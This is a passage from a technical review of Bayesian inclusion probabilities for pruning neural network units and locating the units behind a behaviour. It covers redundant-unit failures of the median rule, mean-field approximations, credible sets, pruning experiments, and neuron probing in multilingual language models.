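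Given suitable priors, the rule gives the best single model for prediction, measured by squared error, in two main cases. Either the explanatory variables are uncorrelated, or the candidate models form a sequence in which each adds a variable to the last.

The median model often does well outside these cases. Barbieri and Berger tried it on a standard dataset with 13 observations and four correlated variables, whose inclusion probabilities were 0.95, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.55. It keeps the first, second and fourth variables. Its posterior probability is 0.19, lower than the 0.28 of the most probable model, which keeps only the first two. But its excess prediction loss is 0.18, compared with 8.19 for the most probable model.

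Barbieri and Berger also describe a case where the rule fails, which they credit to the statistician Merlise Clyde. Suppose there are at least three variables, all nearly identical and all nearly perfect predictors, and each candidate model may contain at most one of them. The posterior probability is divided among the variables, so each falls below one half. The rule drops them all and keeps a model that predicts badly. They had not seen this in practice, but near-copies are a serious concern in neural networks, where several units often carry similar information.

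### Three units that can each do the job

The same thing happens when models may contain any combination of units. Suppose any one of three units is enough for a behaviour, and each has a prior inclusion probability of 0.1. The Bayes factor for a network with exactly one of them over a network with none is 1,000. Each additional unit multiplies that factor by 0.1, because it adds free weights without improving the fit.

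Multiplying each combination's prior probability by its Bayes factor gives:

- no units: 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729
- one particular unit: 0.1 × 0.9² × 1,000 = 81, and there are three such combinations
- two particular units: 0.1² × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9, and again there are three
- all three units: 0.1³ × 10 = 0.01

The total is 246.4. The combinations that include any one unit add up to 81 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.01 = 82.8, so each unit's inclusion probability is 82.8/246.4, or 0.34. The median rule therefore drops all three units, even though the probability that at least one is needed is 1 − 0.729/246.4, or 0.997.

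Raising the Bayes factor from 1,000 to a million would leave each unit's probability at 0.34, because the evidence supports all three equally. Removing the penalty for extra copies would raise each probability only to 0.37. That penalty might be absent with gates on a frozen network, because there is no slab.

More copies make each unit look less important:

| Number of copies | Inclusion probability of each | Probability that at least one is needed |
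|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.9996 |

When a unit has copies, an inclusion probability below the prior is no longer evidence against including it, as it would be for a single unit. With ten copies, each unit's probability ends up close to its prior of 0.1, as though the data were uninformative about it, and with twenty copies each probability falls below the prior.

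Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, analysed linear regression with exact copies of a variable. Under a prior that treats all combinations containing at least one copy as equivalent, the best predictive model depends on the probability that at least one copy is included, not on each copy's own probability. The median rule goes wrong when the probability of including at least one copy is above one half but each copy's own probability is below it. They argue that the resulting loss of predictive accuracy is usually small, and smaller than the loss from choosing the most probable model.

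That is reassuring for compression but not for removing a behaviour. An engineer compressing the network who drops all three units will see accuracy fall and can put one back. Someone trying to remove the behaviour will find no unit with a high probability and so leave all three in place.

### What the mean-field approximation does with copies

The mean-field approximation treats the units as independent, which changes the answer. For two copies with the same numbers as before, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.495 to the first copy alone, 0.495 to the second alone, 0.0055 to both and 0.0045 to neither. Each copy therefore has an inclusion probability of about 0.50.

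As in the earlier two-unit example, an independent approximation that gives each copy an inclusion probability of 0.5 wastes half its probability on including both copies or neither. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior is 1.62. Setting one copy's probability to 1 and the other's to 0 leaves out one of two equally good explanations, but the divergence is only 0.70. The best independent fit is very close to this, with probabilities of 0.990 and 0.012 and a divergence of 0.68.

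The two copies are interchangeable, so there are two equally good fits, and the starting point decides which one the procedure finds. Suppose one updates the copies in turn, as in the regression methods described earlier. When copy B is absent, adding copy A multiplies the weight of the combination by 111. When B is present, adding A divides it by 90. Averaging the logarithms over B's current probability, b, gives

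log-odds of A = 4.71 − 9.21b

and the same formula holds with A and B exchanged. If both start at 0.5, the first update moves A to 0.53. B then falls to 0.47, A rises to 0.60, B falls to 0.30, A rises to 0.88 and B falls to 0.03. A wins only because it went first. Had B started at 0.6, A's first update would have taken it down to 0.31, and B would have won.

With three copies, the approximation likewise gives one an inclusion probability near 1 and the others probabilities near 0. For compression, this is better than the exact answer, because the median rule now keeps exactly one copy and the behaviour survives. It also fits the guarantee that Jantre and colleagues prove, since a network with any one of the copies computes the right function. For removal, it is worse than a low probability, because it marks one unit as important and the other two as unimportant with near certainty. Zeroing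 the chosen unit would leave two others that can each produce the behaviour.

Regression experiments show the same overconfidence. *Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* (2026) compared a mean-field fit with a sampling run on 50 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 variables and 500 observations. The two methods mostly agreed on which variables to include, but the mean-field probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. The paper warns that this can produce overconfident choices when variables are highly correlated. Its approximation already lets the coefficients be correlated and treats only the inclusion indicators as independent, so a more flexible distribution for the weights would not fix this.

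*Approximating posteriors with high-dimensional nuisance parameters via integrated rotated Gaussian approximation* (2019) compared three fast approximations in simulations with correlated variables. Variational Bayes was the quickest and had the largest errors in its inclusion probabilities.

One could refit the model from several starting points and look for units that replace one another. This makes sense for gates or recorded activations, but when the weights are free, one would first have to match the units between runs.

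### Three units that are all needed

Inclusion probabilities work much better when a behaviour needs several units together. Suppose the behaviour requires all three units, and the Bayes factor for the full set is 1,000. Any smaller set explains nothing, and its Bayes factor is multiplied by 0.1 for each unit it contains. With the same prior of 0.1, each unit's inclusion probability is 0.57, and the median rule keeps all three. If the Bayes factor for the full set rises to 100,000, each probability rises to 0.99, as it should.

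The probability is only 0.57 at first because the prior probability that all three units are present is one in a thousand. A mean-field fit can also get stuck if it starts with all three units nearly off. Switching on any one of them alone appears useless, so the fit may never reach the solution in which the three work together. This is a good reason to start with every unit on, as Jantre and colleagues do.

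A high inclusion probability is therefore a better guide when the behaviour requires all of the units. It is also more useful for removing the behaviour then, because zeroing any one of the units stops it.

### Joint and conditional probabilities

The most direct remedy is to report probabilities for sets of units as well as single units. *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (2016) describes the probability that several variables appear together and the probability that one appears given that another is present or absent.

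The second version clearly separates redundant units from jointly required ones. In the example with two copies, B's inclusion probability is 0.01 if A is in the model and 0.99 if A is out. In the example with three required units and a Bayes factor of 1,000, it is 0.99 if A is in and 0.01 if A is out. B's overall probability alone would not distinguish the two examples, because it is 0.50 in the first and 0.57 in the second.

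*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Ghosh and Ghattas reached a similar conclusion about strongly correlated variables. They recommended routinely calculating joint inclusion probabilities, because the posterior may have several peaks that single-variable probabilities don't show.

This remedy needs an approximation that keeps the dependence between units, which a mean-field fit does not. The number of sets is also a problem, because a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and pairs are not always enough. In the example with three copies, the probability that at least one copy in the set is needed is only 0.67 for a given pair, compared with 0.997 for all three.

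### Dilution priors

Copies also distort the prior. If each of ten copies has a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, the prior probability that at least one is included is 0.999, so the analyst starts out almost certain that one of them belongs in the model. A *dilution prior* avoids this by dividing a fixed amount of prior probability among the copies.

For k exact copies, Barbieri and colleagues give each one a prior of

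1 − (1 − p)^(1/k)

where p is the prior for a unit with no copies. With three copies and p = 0.1, each has a prior of 0.035, and the probability that at least one is included is 0.1, the same as for any other unit.

This makes the joint probability fairer, but it doesn't fix the median rule. In the example with three copies, the probability that at least one is needed becomes 0.991, but each unit's own probability falls from 0.336 to 0.331, still below the rule's cutoff of 0.5. Barbieri and colleagues also caution that the right approach is much less clear when variables are correlated in more complicated ways than exact copying.

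Ma (2018), in *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation*, offers a more flexible way to build such priors. The prior generates a model by adding one variable at a time, and the chance of choosing each variable can depend on those already chosen. An analyst can therefore make a variable less likely to enter once a copy of it is in the model, or force a block of variables to enter together.

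When pruning to remove a capability, it may be better to force redundant gates to be on or off together. If three such gates form a block, and extra copies carry no penalty, a prior of 0.1 and a Bayes factor of 1,000 give the block an inclusion probability of 0.99. But this requires knowing which units belong in the block before fitting the model.

### Credible sets

Geneticists face a severe form of the same problem when they look for the DNA variants that affect a trait, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) notes that correlations between neighbouring variants often exceed 0.99. A method that selects only one of them will often select the wrong one.

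*A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects". The method writes the regression coefficients as a sum of several lists, each with exactly one non-zero entry. For each single effect, it spreads a total probability of 1 over the variables that might be responsible. It fits the effects in turn and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

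The output is a *credible set* for each effect. A 95% credible set has at least a 95% probability of containing a variable with a real effect. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) explains how to build one by sorting the variables from most to least probable and adding them until their probabilities sum to at least 0.95. If three units are identical, each has a probability of one third. Two sum to only 0.67, so the set contains all three.

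SuSiE's approximation also assumes independence, but between effects rather than between variables. Each effect selects only one variable, so the method can directly represent "exactly one of these three copies".

SuSiE requires the user to set the maximum number of effects, and the reported sets can change with that choice. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* found that SuSiE sometimes returned overlapping sets, or sets containing variants highly correlated with ones it had already selected. The researchers tried maximums from 2 to 10 and kept the largest that avoided the problem.

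SuSiE is a regression method, so one could apply it to recorded activations to find groups of units that carry the same information. A credible set would be a better list of candidates than the units with inclusion probabilities above one half, but it would not show which of them to zero. Geneticists usually assume that one variant in the set is responsible and the rest have no effect. In a network, every unit in the set might be able to produce the behaviour, so removing the behaviour would require zeroing them all. Or only one might affect the output, in which case zeroing the rest could do needless damage.

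The credible set can also be too small. If three units are near-copies and one predicts the property slightly better than the others, its inclusion probability will approach 1 with enough data. The set will then contain only that unit, even though either of the others would do almost as well. The method would also not group a unit with a backup that becomes active only after that unit is switched off, because their activations would not be correlated in recordings made before the switch-off.

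## Experiments that train networks under a spike-and-slab prior

Networks trained under a spike-and-slab prior can often lose most of their units and stay almost as accurate. This fits the theory, which more readily guarantees that a network learns the right function than that it keeps the right units. It is much less clear whether the prior keeps the right units in practice, because the researchers wanted smaller networks and mainly measured size and accuracy.

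### The original node-selection experiments

In one simulation, Jantre and colleagues generated data from a network with two inputs and two hidden units, added a little noise, and fitted a network with 20 hidden units to the data. Fitting removed the surplus units, and the resulting network predicted about as well as a dense Bayesian network that used all 20. A network that started with 100 hidden units also ended up very sparse.

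Even here, the surviving units may not match the true ones. Each true unit has incoming weights of size 10 and 15 and a bias of size 5, but the slab has a standard deviation of 1. The slab-penalty formula therefore gives each true unit a penalty of at least 175 nats. This strongly favours smaller weights, even if they reproduce the function slightly less well.

Their second simulation used a function that is not itself a network:

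y = 7x₂/(1 + x₁²) + sin(x₃x₄) + 2x₅ + noise

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each on 3,000 examples. The fitted network kept seven units in the first layer and one in the second. Its root mean squared error on test data was 1.195, compared with 1.161 for the dense network. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 1. A rival method that selects individual weights kept nine units in the first layer and seven in the second, with an error of 1.276.

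With only one unit left in the second layer, every prediction depends on it, and zeroing it would stop the network from responding to its inputs. Its inclusion probability should therefore be close to 1, but this is not evidence that the unit is responsible for any particular part of the function.

On six standard regression datasets, the method kept between 18% and 81% of the units in a single hidden layer, and the pruned network's error was usually close to the dense network's. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it removed about 80% of the 400 units in the first hidden layer and 90% of the 400 in the second. Accuracy peaked while most units were still present, fell as they dropped out, and settled about two percentage points below the dense network's. A two-point drop could conceal the complete loss of a behaviour that matters for only 2% of the test images.

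Jantre and colleagues also trained networks that started with 400, 800 and 1,200 units per hidden layer, and these shrank towards a similar size. This suggests that the fitted probabilities contain some information about how many units a task needs, though not about which ones.

In 2023, Jantre and colleagues extended the method to image networks in which each unit is a channel that applies one learned filter across the whole image. With the group horseshoe slab, a small network classified 98.98% of MNIST digits correctly using 13% of the original computation, compared with 99.03% for the dense Bayesian version. The method removed less from a 20-layer network trained on colour photographs, which kept about 86% of its computation even though each channel's prior inclusion probability was only one in 10,000.

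These results are averages over three runs, which did not always produce networks of the same size. With the normal slab, the small MNIST network kept 6.2% of its weights on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points. Networks of different sizes can therefore perform almost equally well.

### Neural Atom Prevalence

In July 2026, *Neural Feature Governance* introduced a method called Neural Atom Prevalence, in which an "atom" is a unit. It combines the prior of Jantre and colleagues with an older pruning technique and a new rule for choosing units:

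1. **Prune small weights.** Train the network, delete the weights with the smallest absolute values, return the others to their initial values, and repeat. On MNIST, the researchers did this five times with a pruning fraction of 35%.
2. **Fit the spike-and-slab model** to the network that remains, using soft indicators throughout. The size and weights of the pruned network determine the prior inclusion probabilities.
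3. **Choose a size for each layer** by finding the most probable number of included units.
4. **Keep that number of units**, taking those with the highest inclusion probabilities.
5. **Reset and retrain.** Return the selected units to their initial weights and train the smaller network again.

The third step uses the *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which is the distribution of the number of heads when one tosses several coins with different biases. Let Pⱼ(k) be the probability that exactly k of the first j units are included, and let γⱼ be the inclusion probability of unit j. Then

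Pⱼ(k) = (1 − γⱼ)Pⱼ₋₁(k) + γⱼPⱼ₋₁(k − 1)

If exactly k of the first j units are included, then either unit j is excluded and k of the earlier units are included, or unit j is included and k − 1 of the earlier units are. The computer can therefore add one unit at a time instead of listing every combination.

Suppose a layer has three units with inclusion probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4. The probabilities of including zero, one, two and three units are 0.03, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.16. The most probable size is two, so the method keeps the units at 0.9 and 0.45. The median probability rule would keep only the unit at 0.9.

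The size rule helps when redundant units split the inclusion probability between them. In the earlier example of three such units at 0.34 each, it would keep one where the median rule kept none, so the network would still show the behaviour after compression. But the rule treats the units as independent, which gives a probability of 0.29 that none is included, compared with 0.003 under the exact posterior.

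The researchers compared their results with those of the original method and a dense Bayesian network:

| Task | Units at start | Kept by Jantre and colleagues | Result | Kept by Neural Atom Prevalence | Result | Dense result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated function | 20 + 20 | 7 + 1 | 1.195 | 6 + 6 | 1.21 | 1.161 |
| Concrete strength | 50 | 21 | 7.92 | 12.5 on average | 6.32 | 7.34 |
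| Year of a song | 100 | 71 | 8.68 | 44 | 8.80 | 8.67 |
| MNIST digits | 400 + 400 | about 80 + 40 | about 97% | 20 + 43 | about 97% | 99% |

The first three rows give test errors, and the last gives accuracy. In the simulated case, the error was about 1.15 before the final selection and about 1.20 after retraining. The older method kept fewer units in total and had a slightly lower error. On the concrete data, the new method beat both comparisons, but a network with a horseshoe prior that kept all 50 units had an error of only 5.34 in the original study. The improvement on the older method is therefore weak evidence that the new one found the right dozen units.

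The inclusion probabilities also affected the selection of units more in some experiments than in others. In the simulated case, the researchers attribute the fall from 20 to 6 units per layer mainly to magnitude pruning. On MNIST, magnitude pruning removed only 20 units from the first layer and almost none from the second, so the inclusion probabilities accounted for nearly all the selection.

The number of inputs probably explains much of this difference. If each round deletes 35% of the remaining weights, about 12% survive five rounds. A first-layer unit in the MNIST network would then keep about 90 of its 784 incoming weights on average, and it disappears only if it loses them all. A first-layer unit in the simulated network is much more likely to lose all its incoming weights because it has only five. MNIST is therefore the better test of the inclusion probabilities.

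### Resetting the weights

Returning the selected units to their initial weights discards what they had learned, so the 97% accuracy after retraining shows only that 20 and 43 units can learn to classify digits from those starting values, not that the same units stored the ability in the larger network.

The result may not even show that the choice of units mattered. Before training, the units in a layer are random draws from the same distribution, so 20 and 43 units picked at random might have learned the task just as well. *Neural Feature Governance* describes a similar check by Frankle and Carbin, who pruned single weights. When they gave their pruned networks new random starting values, the networks did no better than randomly pruned ones, which suggested that the original starting values mattered. *Neural Atom Prevalence* does not report comparing its selected network with randomly chosen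 units or with the same network given new starting values.

To test whether zeroing the selected units would remove the capability, one could also retrain the discarded units, 380 in the first layer and 357 in the second. If they also reached 97%, the selected units would be sufficient for the task but not necessary. Zeroing the selected units might stop the behaviour temporarily, but the rest of the network could relearn it.

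### Using inclusion probabilities as explanations

Some researchers use inclusion probabilities to explain a network as well as to shrink it. In 2019, Hubin and Storvik proposed the *latent binary Bayesian neural network*, which gives each weight its own on/off indicator. In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) let every input connect directly to every later layer, so a simple relationship does not have to pass through hidden units. After training, they apply the median probability rule and trace the *active paths*, the unbroken chains of kept weights from an input to an output. A hidden unit on no active path can be ignored, even if some of its weights were kept.

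They tested this on data with four inputs, of which only x₁ and x₂ determined the answer. They made x₃ increasingly similar to x₁ and left x₄ unrelated to the others. The network started with 1,544 weights, and they trained it ten times with different random seeds at each level of similarity.

When the true rule was linear and x₃ was independent of x₁, every run kept exactly two weights, one from each true input straight to the output. When x₃ was 90% x₁ and 10% independent variation, a correlation of about 0.99, every run also kept x₃. Accuracy was 99.9% in both cases. A version that allowed dependence between weights did no better, and included x₃ in every run even when x₃ was half x₁ and half independent variation.

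The extra input, x₃, can have had only a small effect, because a large weight on it would add its independent variation and push cases near the boundary to the wrong side. Keeping accuracy at 99.9% requires the weight on x₃ to be at most about 6% of the weight on x₂. The active path therefore includes an input that is irrelevant and nearly unused.

When the true rule included squares and a product of x₁ and x₂, the networks again chose the correct inputs in every run, as long as x₃ was not too similar to x₁. Their internal structures varied much more, so networks that choose the same inputs can still route them differently. With x₃ independent, the more flexible version used from 18 to 109 weights across ten runs, while accuracy stayed between 99.6% and 99.8%.

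Høyheim and colleagues also fitted a linear model with the same kind of selection to these data. At the highest level of similarity, all ten runs kept x₂. Five also kept x₁ but not x₃, and the other five kept x₃ but not x₁. A mean-field approximation makes this arbitrary choice between near-copies, and the random seed determines which one it keeps.

Their experiment on mouse proteins comes closer to explaining one behaviour among several. The network sorted mice into eight classes, and the researchers could trace the paths to each class separately. But in every run, all the paths went straight from a protein measurement to a class. The network had become a linear model with no hidden units in use, so the explanation showed which proteins mattered but could not locate anything inside the network.

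On MNIST, the method reached 97% accuracy with 935 weights, while the selected network in Neural Atom Prevalence has room for about 17,000 weights and biases. Two very different structures can therefore reach the same accuracy, which is another reason not to treat either as *the* set of components that digit recognition requires.

### Calibrated predictions and calibrated inclusion

A network's predictions are *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of similarly confident predictions, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. Neural Atom Prevalence had an error of 0.10 on MNIST and was mostly overconfident. It did better in the simulated regression, where its 95% prediction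 intervals contained the true value 93.4% of the time.

Inclusion probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the units with an inclusion probability of 0.8 are necessary to the model. Good predictive calibration cannot establish this, because two networks can make identical predictions with different units.

In the linear experiment by Høyheim and colleagues, the mean-field network's predictions were well calibrated even when its inclusion probabilities were wrong. Its calibration error was 0.004 both when x₃ was independent of x₁ and when x₃ was nearly a copy of x₁. Yet in the second case, all ten runs gave the irrelevant input a path with an inclusion probability above one half. A network can also have correct inclusion probabilities but poorly calibrated predictions, so the overconfident digit predictions in *Neural Feature Governance* do not prove that its inclusion probabilities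 are wrong. The paper does warn, however, that the mean-field approximation may settle on a poor solution and misidentify the important units.

To test directly whether inclusion probabilities are calibrated, one could draw many networks from the prior, generate a dataset from each, and fit the model to every dataset. Components given an inclusion probability of 0.8 should be present in the generating network about 80% of the time. This is straightforward to check for inputs but harder for hidden units, which can be reordered without changing the network's output and are therefore difficult to match between the fitted and generating networks.

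### Whether another run keeps the same units

None of these studies reports how often the same hidden units survive when training is repeated. Neural Atom Prevalence fixed the random seed at 42 throughout. The narrow bands around its MNIST accuracy curves come from repeated draws from one fitted model, so they do not show how much a new training run would differ. For the concrete data, the paper repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and found that the number of units kept was steady, at about a quarter of the original 50, but it does not say whether the same units were kept each time.

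In the second simulation by Jantre and colleagues, the reported spread in error is calculated over the last 1,000 passes of training, so it also leaves out how results vary when training is restarted. Their image-network results account for this variation by averaging over three runs, but only for accuracy and size.

A simple test would start several runs from the same initial weights and change only the order of the training examples. Units could then be matched across runs, so one could count how many survive in both of any two runs. If each run kept 20 of 400 first-layer units at random, two runs would share one unit on average; if each kept 43, they would share between four and five. An overlap well above these numbers would show that the selection is repeatable from those initial weights, but not that the discarded units were unable to perform the same function.

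If the runs started from different initial weights, the researcher would have to match units by what they do, for instance by comparing their activations on the same images. If the surviving units responded in similar ways across runs, that would be some evidence that the task needs particular kinds of unit, even if their positions in the layer are random.

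## Evidence from reading neurons: which ones predict a property

One group of researchers has predicted grammatical properties from a trained language model's activations, using a classifier and a separate inclusion probability for each neuron. The results suggest that grammatical information is spread over many neurons and that languages partly share these neurons. But the classifier is not part of the network, and the neurons that help it predict a property are often not the ones the network uses.

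### One classifier for every subset

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for the neurons that encode grammatical properties, such as whether a word is singular or plural. They studied multilingual BERT (m-BERT), an early language model that represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers. They call each number a neuron, although it combines contributions from every earlier layer and has no single group of incoming weights to zero.

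Training a separate probe on every subset of neurons would take 2⁷⁶⁸ probes. Even a greedy search, which adds the best remaining neuron at each step, would need more than 37,000 to choose 50 neurons. Stańczak and colleagues therefore train a single probe that has to work with any subset. For a label y and a word vector h, it predicts

p(y | h) = Σ p(C) · p(y | h, C)

The sum runs over all subsets C, and p(C) is the prior probability of C. The last term is the prediction of a linear classifier when its inputs from neurons outside C are set to zero.

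This sum is far too long to calculate, so they learn an approximate distribution over subsets, q(C). In its simplest form, *Poisson sampling*, neuron j enters the subset with its own probability γⱼ, independently of the others. This is the same mean-field form that Jantre and colleagues use for units. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

Σₙ { E[ln p(yₙ | hₙ, C) + ln p(C)] + H(q) }

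n runs over the labelled words, E is an average over subsets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which is highest when every γⱼ is one half. Each training step draws five subsets, improves the classifier's predictions on them, and raises the probability of the subsets that predicted well. A second version, *conditional Poisson sampling*, draws the subset's size first, so small subsets are drawn as often as large ones.

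### How these probabilities differ from spike-and-slab ones

The probe's prior gives every subset of the 768 neurons the same probability, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each neuron. Subsets drawn from this prior contain about 384 neurons on average and almost never fewer than 300. Under a sparse prior with an inclusion probability of 0.01, the average would be about eight. Under the uniform prior, the inclusion probability of a neuron that contributes nothing stays at 0.5, which is the cutoff of the median probability rule.

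The classifier uses one set of weights for every subset of neurons, with a mild penalty on their size. These weights have no slab either, so including a neuron incurs no slab penalty.

The probe also treats evidence differently. A spike-and-slab regression assumes that one unknown subset lies behind the whole dataset, so evidence for a neuron builds up as examples are added. The probe sums over subsets separately for each word, which means that the entropy term grows as fast as the evidence does. Stańczak and colleagues also multiply the entropy by 0.01, because this slightly improved their results. Setting the slope of the bound to zero then gives, at the best fit,

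ln(γⱼ/(1 − γⱼ)) = 100 × (average gain in log-probability per word from including neuron j)

A neuron that adds 0.01 nats per word therefore has a probability of 0.73, whether there are a thousand words or a million. This makes γⱼ closer to a measure of effect size than a spike-and-slab inclusion probability is, but its scale depends on the factor of 0.01. Without that factor, the same neuron would have a probability of 0.5025, and even a neuron that raised the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 1 on every word would reach only 0.67.

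The model in *Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* puts a point mass and a normal slab on each coefficient, so fitting it to the same activations could give true inclusion probabilities for a two-valued property. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (Mai, Quiroz and Tran, 2026) covers linear regression and also treats the predictors, which here would be neurons, as independent. Under suitable conditions, however, its probabilities converge to the exact ones as the method uses more samples. That should prevent the arbitrary choice between copies that an ordinary mean-field fit makes.

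After training, Stańczak and colleagues choose the final neurons by starting with an empty subset and repeatedly adding whichever neuron most improves the probe's predictions on held-out words. They do not use γⱼ to make this choice. The learned probabilities matter mainly because they train the classifier to work when neurons are missing.

### What the probe found in m-BERT

The experiments covered 29 combinations of language and property in Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. The main score was *normalised mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about a property that the probe's predictions remove. It is 1 for perfect predictions and can be negative if a probe assigns high probability to wrong answers.

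For six of the combinations, the researchers also retrained a probe from scratch on each subset, to see how much information sharing one classifier loses. These are the average scores on randomly chosen neurons:

| Neurons in subset | Poisson sampling | Conditional Poisson sampling | Retrained for each subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
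| 250 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 768 (all) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

A probe retrained on 100 randomly chosen neurons removes about half the uncertainty, compared with 81% when it uses all of them. Many different sets of neurons must therefore carry much the same information, and individual inclusion probabilities are least reliable when this happens. The shared classifier also loses the most on small subsets, which a search for a few responsible neurons depends on.

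Across all 29 combinations, the Poisson version beat an older linear probe in at least 95% of comparisons at every subset size. Against a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, it won 21% of comparisons with 10 neurons but 98% with 250.

### Whether languages share neurons

In a follow-up, *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) applied the Poisson version to 43 languages and 14 grammatical properties, using m-BERT and two sizes of a similar model, XLM-R. They chose 50 neurons for each property in each language. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these, or ten neurons, while two random choices of 50 from 768 would share about three.

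The overlap varied widely between properties. For grammatical number, it was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs in m-BERT and 74% in the larger of the two XLM-R models, but for mood the figures were 0% and 5%. Related languages shared more neurons, as did languages with more training data. Stańczak and colleagues concluded that larger models share fewer neurons between languages, but from the smaller XLM-R to the larger, the proportion of pairs with significant overlap rose from 51% to 74% for number and from 27% to 70% for part of speech.

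Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, used the same probe on saved checkpoints of the language model BLOOM. When two languages shared more neurons, skills taught in one transferred better to the other, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.72. Some of the correlation may come from two bad checkpoints, in which languages shared almost no neurons and performance was poor even in English. But the correlations were still 0.53 and 0.57 in the largest model, which had no such collapse.

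Since then, researchers have tested for shared grammar by changing activations as well as reading them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied two models with 8 billion parameters. Instead of neurons, they used *sparse autoencoder features*, which are directions in the activations found by a separately trained network. Each feature tends to respond to one concept. Languages shared up to half of the 32 most influential features for a property. Removing the shared features cut the accuracy of probes on Llama 3 to 61%, but this still tests the probes rather than the model's output. Their translation experiment is better evidence because adjusting the features changed the grammar of the model's output.

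Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for a single direction that controls a choice such as whether a model writes a singular or plural verb. A direction found in one language also worked in others, with a stronger effect when the two languages had similar grammar. They tested 15 languages and four models of up to 3.4 billion parameters, and found no significant overall effect of model size. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied attention heads in 29 languages and found a compatible result, that overlapping heads handle verb inflection in the languages that have it.

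These interventions make shared grammar more credible than neuron overlap alone, which can have other causes. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), for example, shuffling the words of the input left most of the identified neurons the same, so many of them cannot depend on sentence structure.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the neurons associated with social bias overlapped by only 6.6% to 30.6% between pairs of languages in Llama, Gemma and Olmo. Someone who tried to remove social bias by pruning neurons chosen from English examples alone would miss most of those identified in the other languages.

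### Information the network does not use

A probe can rely on information that the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed in m-BERT that the neurons most useful to a probe are not always the ones the model uses. They compared two rankings derived from probes with a simpler one, which sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, masculine and feminine words. Probes that used the simpler ranking's top neurons usually performed worse, but altering those neurons was more likely to change the grammatical property in the model's output.

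They also found that zeroing is a poor test in this model. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the model's predictions. Zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons for Spanish gender never produced the same word in the wrong gender, whereas shifting those neurons towards their average values for the other gender did so 37% of the time. A few neurons may therefore still contribute to a behaviour even if zeroing them doesn't break it.

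Researchers still use the simpler ranking. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks neurons in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models by their difference in average activation on 113 classification tasks, without computing a posterior over subsets of neurons.

Even a probe may not need the selected neurons if other neurons carry the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected 53 to 92 neurons that distinguished human writing from AI writing, then replaced their activations with averages. On text from GPT-4, the accuracy of a probe reading all 9,216 neurons fell by only 0.03 percentage points from 98.8%. The effect was similarly small for four of the other five text generators. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) predicts that a standard penalty for selecting few neurons would also choose arbitrarily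 among correlated ones.

### Probe-selected and ablation-selected units

*Ablation* means replacing a unit's output with zero or another fixed value to see what changes. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared ablation with probing in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each kind of image, such as bookcases, they divided the units in a layer into a four-by-four grid with equal numbers in each cell. They sorted the units by *selectivity*, which is how much more a unit responded to that kind of image than to others, and by average activity on all images.

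For every cell, they trained a probe to recognise the class from that cell's units alone. They then zeroed the same units and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked guesses. Probes did well with units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images, but for most of these units, zeroing had little effect. The largest drops came from zeroing the cell whose units were both the most selective and the most active. In one AlexNet layer, this moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places.

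Hayne and colleagues concluded that the units identified by probing are only weakly related to those identified by ablation. Activity may have seemed important partly because they ablated units by setting their outputs to zero, which changes the output of a very active unit more than that of a less active one. Replacing each output with its average would have been a useful check. They also removed one unit at a time, so other units may have compensated.

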